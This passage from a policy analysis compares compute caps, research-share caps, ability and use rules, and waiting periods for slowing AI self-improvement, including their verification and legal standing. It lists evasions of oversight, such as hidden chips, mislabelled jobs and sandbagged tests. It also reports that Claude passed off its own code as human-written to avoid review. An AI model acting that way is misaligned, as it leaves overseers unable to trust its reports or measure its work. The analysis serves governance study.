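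Automation makes the reply stronger if the cap also covers the compute that runs AI researchers, as Larsen and Dean's does. If AI systems do all the research, both labour and experiments fall to 23%, and so does the pace of progress. Efficiency then improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the rate assumed above for strict research limits. A cap that excluded the AI researchers' compute would slow progress much less, especially if more thinking can substitute for experiments.

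These calculations leave out two changes that would weaken the cap over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs, so a fixed budget allows more experiments. AI systems might also get better at choosing small experiments that predict results at large scale. A regulator would probably have to keep lowering the experiment budget, and would need good measurements of software progress to know how fast.

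### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty would have to account for the many chips that companies and governments already own, which is harder than counting new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence agencies, power-use monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The count would have to be quite accurate, because a company that owned 100,000 H100s and hid 1% of them could complete a forbidden 10^24 run about once a month.

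Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Training a new model uses chips differently from running a finished one, and large training runs depend on fast connections between chips, so the treaty's technical body could restrict those connections at monitored sites. But reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. A model practising a coding task generates text in much the same way as one answering a customer, and the work becomes training only when the lab uses the result to adjust the weights. Some companies also train on their customers' conversations.

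Share caps need still more detailed records. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would log every job's chip-hours, model and data, and who started it. AI systems and people would classify the jobs, and the company would convert hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it said did not make AI more capable. A third-party auditor would check the result.

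On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version of this system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. Two of the evasions that worry them most are using another company's chips and labelling capability research as something else. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a lab with a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed.

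This error is larger than a regulator would like, but it may be smaller than the error in measuring research ability. A score of 78% on OpenAI's debugging test has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if nobody tries to cheat. Computing also leaves records outside the lab, such as electricity bills and chip orders, which an auditor can compare with the company's figures.

### The case against a fixed share

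A percentage cap lets companies with more chips do more research. With a 15% cap, a company that owns a million chips can use 150,000 for capability research, while one that owns 200,000 can use 30,000. A company with many paying customers would therefore have a lasting advantage over one that mostly does research. Limiting the law to five labs, as Becker intends, would protect start-ups but not the smaller labs among the five.

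A cap set as a percentage also lets research compute grow. If a company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips, and the share used for research is cut from 64% to 15%, its research compute returns to the old amount in about 15 months. It keeps growing after that, but stays about 15 months behind where it would have been without the cut. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay. Moving compute to customers could even make the total grow faster, because companies can spend what customers pay on more chips.

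A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid both problems, but legislators would have to choose a number and defend it. The quarterly reviews in SB 27 offer a compromise, since the office could lower the percentage as companies grew. If a company's total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the office would have to cut the permitted share by about a quarter at each review to keep research compute constant, and companies would probably object every time.

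Capability research is also hard to define precisely, as Larsen and Dean admit. They include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This broad definition keeps labs from avoiding the cap by labeling ordinary research as safety work, but the cap would then limit much of the safety research that governments want labs to do.

People who support slowing AI disagree about this kind of limit. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its proportional caps but supports other parts of the bill. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means in practice and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing soon, and worries that they will choose a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one.

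Competition is the best argument for making such a cap compulsory. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favour of SB 27, argues that companies understand the danger but are unwilling to risk falling behind. If only one lab shifted compute away from research, it would help its rivals, whereas a common rule would slow all five labs.

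Labs abroad would not have to comply with American limits. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. They would then take longer to catch up, but a Chinese lab that invented its own methods could still overtake the American ones.

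### After a breakthrough

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train models with a hundredth of the compute. A run at the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that previously required 10^26, and an unmonitored run of 10^22 could match the best model previously allowed. The technical body's Director-General could lower the thresholds at once for up to 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. This would stop new runs only if the agency knew about the breakthrough, and a lab that had already trained a model with the new method would still have it.

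SB 27's quarterly reviews would be slower. They might be adequate while people do most of the research, since software that improves threefold a year improves only about 1.3-fold in a quarter. If full automation made research eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate, software would improve ninefold between reviews.

If a discovery lets small groups train powerful models with less compute, a limit on research ability can stay the same, because it applies to the finished model however little compute went into it. But somebody has to test the models, and the same discovery makes it harder to find every model that needs testing. Compute limits are a better guide to where inspectors should look.

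| | Cap on each training run | Cap on the research share | Limit on research ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors check | The number, location and use of chips | Job records and what each job was for | Test results and the model's ordinary work |
| Likely evasion | Hidden chips and many small runs | Mislabelled jobs and borrowed chips | Deliberately low scores and secret fine-tuning |
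| Cost to ordinary users | No new large models, whatever their purpose | Slower improvement, but more compute for customers | Loss of general models that are too good at AI research |
| After a breakthrough | Permits stronger models until an agency lowers it | Lets each experiment achieve more | Still applies, if inspectors find the model |

For ordinary users, the treaty's cap and a limit on research ability differ less than they seem to. The cap would stop most progress in general assistants, and it would block a large medical model with no skill at AI research unless the council approved an exception. A research-ability limit would allow the medical model but might also keep better assistants off the market. Users would lose the least under a share cap, at least at first, since companies could run existing models for more people.

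### Why the treaty has both

MIRI calls limits on large training runs a "solid start" but adds restrictions on research because better algorithms and hardware make a dangerous model cheaper to train. The training cap also doesn't restrict existing models. Labs trained many of them with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them. Without research limits, people could use those models to help find better methods for the smaller runs that remained legal.

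A ban on research alone would still let labs make models more capable by applying known methods to more chips, which they are buying quickly. The ban would also be hard to verify, since researchers can describe a promising idea on a page and run a small experiment on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers to verify it. The training cap helps here because a secret discovery is much less useful to a lab that can't test it in a large run.

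The two kinds of limit therefore support each other, but the research restrictions in MIRI's *Article VIII* apply to people as well as AI systems. A country that combined a compute cap with a limit only on AI research ability would get less protection. It would prevent automation from speeding up software progress, but human researchers' progress would still weaken the cap, so the country would have to keep lowering it. Each reduction would affect more developers. If software efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to keep the most capable legal model at the same level.

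## Should a rule restrict what a model can do or what it is used for?

A compute cap slows all AI research, whether people or machines do it. A legislature that wants to stop only the self-improvement loop has to define a narrower offence. It could restrict what a model can do (an ability rule), what people use it for (a use rule), or the results of that use (an outcome rule).

### Five tests for a target

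A principled rule should target the cause of the danger. It should cover nearly all harmful activity and little else. People should be able to tell in advance whether an action would break the rule, and inspectors should be able to find out whether anyone has broken it.

These aims can conflict. The 1994 federal assault-weapons ban named particular guns and listed features, so a manufacturer could check any design against it. But critics complain that many of the features had more to do with looking military than with being deadly, and that powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The ban's limit of ten rounds per magazine did better because it was easy to check and a shooter who has to stop and reload gives other people a chance to intervene.

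Suppose a company has a model that could do most of a frontier lab's research, but sells it only to hospitals for paperwork. The company would be breaking an ability rule, although it has done nothing to speed up AI. It would break a use rule only if it used the model to help build a successor, and an outcome rule only if that successor turned out to be superintelligent.

The self-improvement loop needs a capable model and someone to use it for AI research. An ability rule removes the first condition and a use rule removes the second, but an outcome rule removes neither.

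| Test | Ability rule | Use rule | Outcome rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks the cause | Yes | Yes | No, only the effect |
| Covers little that is harmless | No, it also covers models for coding, cryptography and safety research | Mostly | Yes |
| Misses little that is harmful | Misses extra copies of a permitted model | Misses thieves and secret projects | Misses everything before the result |
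| People can know in advance | Only with an agreed test | Usually, except for mixed work | No |
| Inspectors can enforce it | With tests that developers may cheat on | With logs that a lab may falsify | Probably too late |

### The trouble with banning an outcome

Campaigners often define the ban they want by the result they fear, such as human extinction. The legal objection is that nobody can check whether a given model falls under such a ban. An engineer starting a training run can't know whether the model will escape control, and a prosecutor can't prove that it would have. A company's lawyers will look for a way around any ban, and a vague one lets them argue that it doesn't cover any particular model. The bill's drafters therefore have to ask its supporters which thresholds and warning signs they want to prohibit.

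The Sanders–Casar bill tries to do this with its six precursor traits. But it defines a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence, so the definition still depends on an uncertain outcome.

Supporters of outcome bans can argue that any list will be incomplete, and that a lab which finds an unlisted route to superintelligence should not be free to take it. This is a good reason to let an agency add to the list, but a weaker reason to have no list, since the agency could add the new route before the lab had finished.

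American law already has an outcome rule that applies to AI. Under tort liability, a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Congress should keep this liability but can't rely on it alone. Liability deters a company only from harms that would leave somebody able to sue.

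### The case for limiting ability

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do, and a thief has no reason to keep the developer's promises about use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't believe that such attackers are prioritizing this. The warning is about biology, but the same weights also contain the model's skill at AI research.

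A model's owner could also change what it uses the model for. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, which the company can switch off. A lab could move a capable model from customer service to research in an afternoon without training anything, so inspectors enforcing a use rule would get almost no warning. Under an ability rule, the lab would first have to build the forbidden model, which normally takes longer and leaves more evidence. But if a permitted model was already close to the limit, a little secret fine-tuning might be enough to exceed it.

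Theft of a model may matter less for AI research than for biological weapons. Automating research takes a great many chips, and a state with that many probably has its own model that is only months behind, so the theft would save it those months. For a small group with few chips, stolen research ability would be much less useful than stolen knowledge of viruses.

### The case for limiting use

The model that found the attack on HAWK could also speed up Anthropic's training code, and nobody has shown how to remove one skill and keep the other. A rule on use avoids this problem because cryptographers and safety researchers could keep using the model, as long as the law permitted those uses.

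Work inside a lab is also fairly easy to log. Its agents run mostly on computers that the company owns or rents, and each session can leave a record of what someone asked for and what the model did. The amount of use that matters is also large. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its people. The company could not hide that much activity in a few unlogged sessions, and hundreds of its researchers would know about it.

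The model must not be able to alter the records, though. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case in which Claude tried to pass off code it had written as a human's to avoid a second review. An inspector who relied on authorship labels like that would underestimate how much of the research AI was doing.

A use rule also has to separate forbidden work from ordinary work, but much of a lab's work is a mixture of the two. An engineer may ask a model to fix a data pipeline that serves both a customer product and the next training run. A rule against any help with the next model would cover that request, while a rule against only work aimed mainly at the next model would give the lab an incentive to describe the pipeline as a customer project.

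### Fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit meant to prevent full self-improvement. The essay treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. The law would make a lab wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, rather than ban a particular point on the spectrum. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could later lengthen it substantially.

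Anthropic's 14-day wait begins once it has trained a model that advances the frontier, and applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, not a permanent commitment. The Straits Times reports that it could grow longer over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

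A waiting period makes each round take longer but doesn't lower *k*, the yield of each round. If *k* is above one, growth continues, only more slowly. Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor is therefore slightly inaccurate, because a control rod lowers *k*.

The estimated delays are short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second.

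Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The results are similar partly because both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will speed up research, so they don't confirm each other. Gould and Bostock say the delay is so short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is only about a third of a year.

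The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, and no progress happens during any of the waits, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment add up to a delay of 84 days. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do, arguing that a company that may be on its way to destroying the world should take any available delay unconditionally. One reply is that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could give up its lead without slowing the field much. That reply is much less convincing as a defence of the 14-day wait, which would set Anthropic back very little even if nobody followed.

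An inspector could check whether a lab had observed the wait by comparing the date training ended with the date of the first research job that used the model. But someone would still have to decide whether the model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, so this rule about use also depends on a test of ability. A lab could avoid the wait by training a series of small updates, none of them significant. For the estimate, Lifland assumes that the law would apply to every small improvement, and calls that assumption generous.

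### Anthropic's limits on outsiders

Anthropic's earlier restriction, a set of safeguards, made Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, less helpful to customers working on frontier AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original text at length. The hidden methods in that text included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small changes to its weights.

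Researchers were furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the policy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic apologised within two days and ended the secrecy, but kept the restriction. A flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Developers who use Claude's API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to fall back to another model.

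Anthropic's explanation, in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, shows a difficulty for any use rule that depends on automatic filters. People can probe a visible filter until they find a way past it, so making one robust takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower and wrongly flag fewer requests. Anthropic chose hidden filters so that it could release the model quickly. In the revised system card, the company admits that it put coverage ahead of precision and still has to make the filters more precise.

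Howard (2026) made the best-known criticism on 10 June, before the policy changed. Howard was right that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research, since the safeguards applied to the public version. Howard also said that Anthropic had promised to "sabotage" others who tried. Anthropic had said it would limit the model's effectiveness on a narrow set of requests, not that Claude would plant errors. "Sabotage" was still a fair word for the original policy, because a customer could get a deliberately worse answer without being told, but it does not fit the revised one.

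Howard's post leaves out Anthropic's reasons. In the system card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar safeguards, and that its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. It later told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it also did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. These reasons do not fully answer Howard, because the system card also says Anthropic is concerned about the overall pace of AI development, and Anthropic's own research adds to that pace. The restriction would be easier to defend as a safety measure if Anthropic had accepted a similar one on itself in June. The 14-day wait, which came five months later, is a small step in that direction.

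Howard proposes instead that the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everybody else should be free to. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", Howard wrote, but it could still advance. Suppose the second-best lab is three months behind. It could use the leader's model to catch up and then overtake. It would then have to stop using its own best model for this research, but the former leader could start using that model, and the frontier would keep moving as the labs took turns in the lead. The leader could also continue its research with its staff and its older models.

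Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and offers the proposal as what a company should do if it wants to. The proposal better addresses Howard's other worry, which is about power. If only the leading lab can use the best model for research, each advance helps it make the next one, and its lead may grow until nobody can restrain it. Under Howard's rule, no lab could use its best model to extend its own lead. Nathan Lambert similarly accused Anthropic, in Interconnects, of entrenching its position. To avoid entrenching the leading labs, a law would have to restrict their own research at least as strictly as their customers'. A rule that limits a model's abilities does this automatically, unless it exempts some labs, which would then gain the same advantage.

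### A bargain between states

The United States and China could agree not to use AI to improve AI algorithms and leave every other use unrestricted. Both could keep their best models for medicine, industry and defence, which makes the agreement easier to accept than a limit on ability. But either country could then break the agreement by secretly using the models it kept to improve AI algorithms.

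Each side would risk something different. Parekh, citing Amodei's essay, reports that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. This example assumes a nine-month lead and that both countries' researchers would make equal progress without AI. If one country secretly uses AI to work *s* times as fast, it gains *s* − 1 months on the other every month.

| Speed-up from cheating | Time for China to close a nine-month gap, if China cheats | American lead after a year, if the United States cheats |
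| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 18 months | 15 months |
| 2 times | 9 months | 21 months |
| 8 times | About 6 weeks | Almost 8 years |

Inspectors would have a year or more to notice a violation if AI were as helpful as it was in mid-2026, but weeks if research were fully automated and sped up by Forethought's median estimate. The agreement would therefore be safest if the two governments signed it before research was fully automated, and relying on it would become more dangerous as the permitted models improved.

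Cheating on a promise about use would be tempting, as it was under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention came into force in 1975 without any inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for most of the next two decades. AI research at that scale would need data centres, which are easier to find than fermenters, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing.

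A use agreement has one advantage over an ability agreement if a country cheats. The honest country still has its capable models and can start using them the day it discovers the violation, so it loses only what the other side gained before then. Under an ability agreement, it would first have to train a new model while its rival got further ahead. A country might also be less tempted to cheat if it knew the other could respond at once. But a false alarm could end a use agreement just as quickly.

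Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to get a deal. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants talks with China alongside strict controls on chip exports. With fewer chips, China would find it harder to gain much by cheating, but might also be less willing to sign. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland argues that a domestic slowdown alone can't make the risk very small, because doing so would take many years and the American lead is far shorter.

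### Which target would survive in an American court?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how companies might challenge AI laws in the United States. Mark, a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did most of the work, supervised by Scher of MIRI. MIRI's governance team calls the analysis a starting point because the subject lies outside the team's expertise. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech, so any forecast of how these challenges would fare is uncertain.

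Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment's protection of free speech to cover training algorithms but not a model's weights. People write algorithms in readable code and discuss them. In the 1990s a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who needed the government's permission to publish an encryption program. Weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody uses them to express an idea. This distinction favours an ability rule, which restricts who may build or hold weights and leaves researchers free to publish.

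If courts treated AI development as speech, an outright ban would come close to a classic prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. The government can defend such an order only by showing that the speech would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The evidence that AI would cause a disaster is still largely theoretical.

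A licensing requirement is easier to defend in court than a flat ban. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing requirement if its standards were clear, decisions were quick, companies could appeal to a judge, and the government had to justify each refusal. By this reasoning, the licences in Khanna's proposal are more likely to survive a legal challenge than the Sanders–Casar bill's flat prohibition on models with a precursor trait.

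Courts could strike down rules on use under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a language model as that person's own speech. A law against asking a model about training methods would single out a subject, so courts would apply their strictest test and require the government to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law against letting agents run training jobs would concern what software does, and judges have often upheld such restrictions, for example on code that helps people make untraceable guns. Anthropic's limits on its customers don't raise this question, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies.

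Administrative law could be the larger obstacle to a federal rule. An existing agency probably can't impose one without a new statute, since courts expect Congress to authorise decisions of such economic and political importance. Even with a statute, writing regulations may take longer than AI takes to change. This delay is the biggest problem for a rule based on ability, because the agency has to replace its tests once models score near the maximum, while updating a waiting period might require only a change to its length.

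An outcome rule would be the least likely to survive in court. Courts first look for clear standards in a licensing rule, and a criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. "Could lead to superintelligence" would probably meet neither requirement. A licence for models above a published score on a fixed set of research tasks has the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge, provided that the agency can defend the test. A use rule has nearly as good a chance if it covers only training jobs and automated experiments at large companies, and it would be easier to keep up to date.
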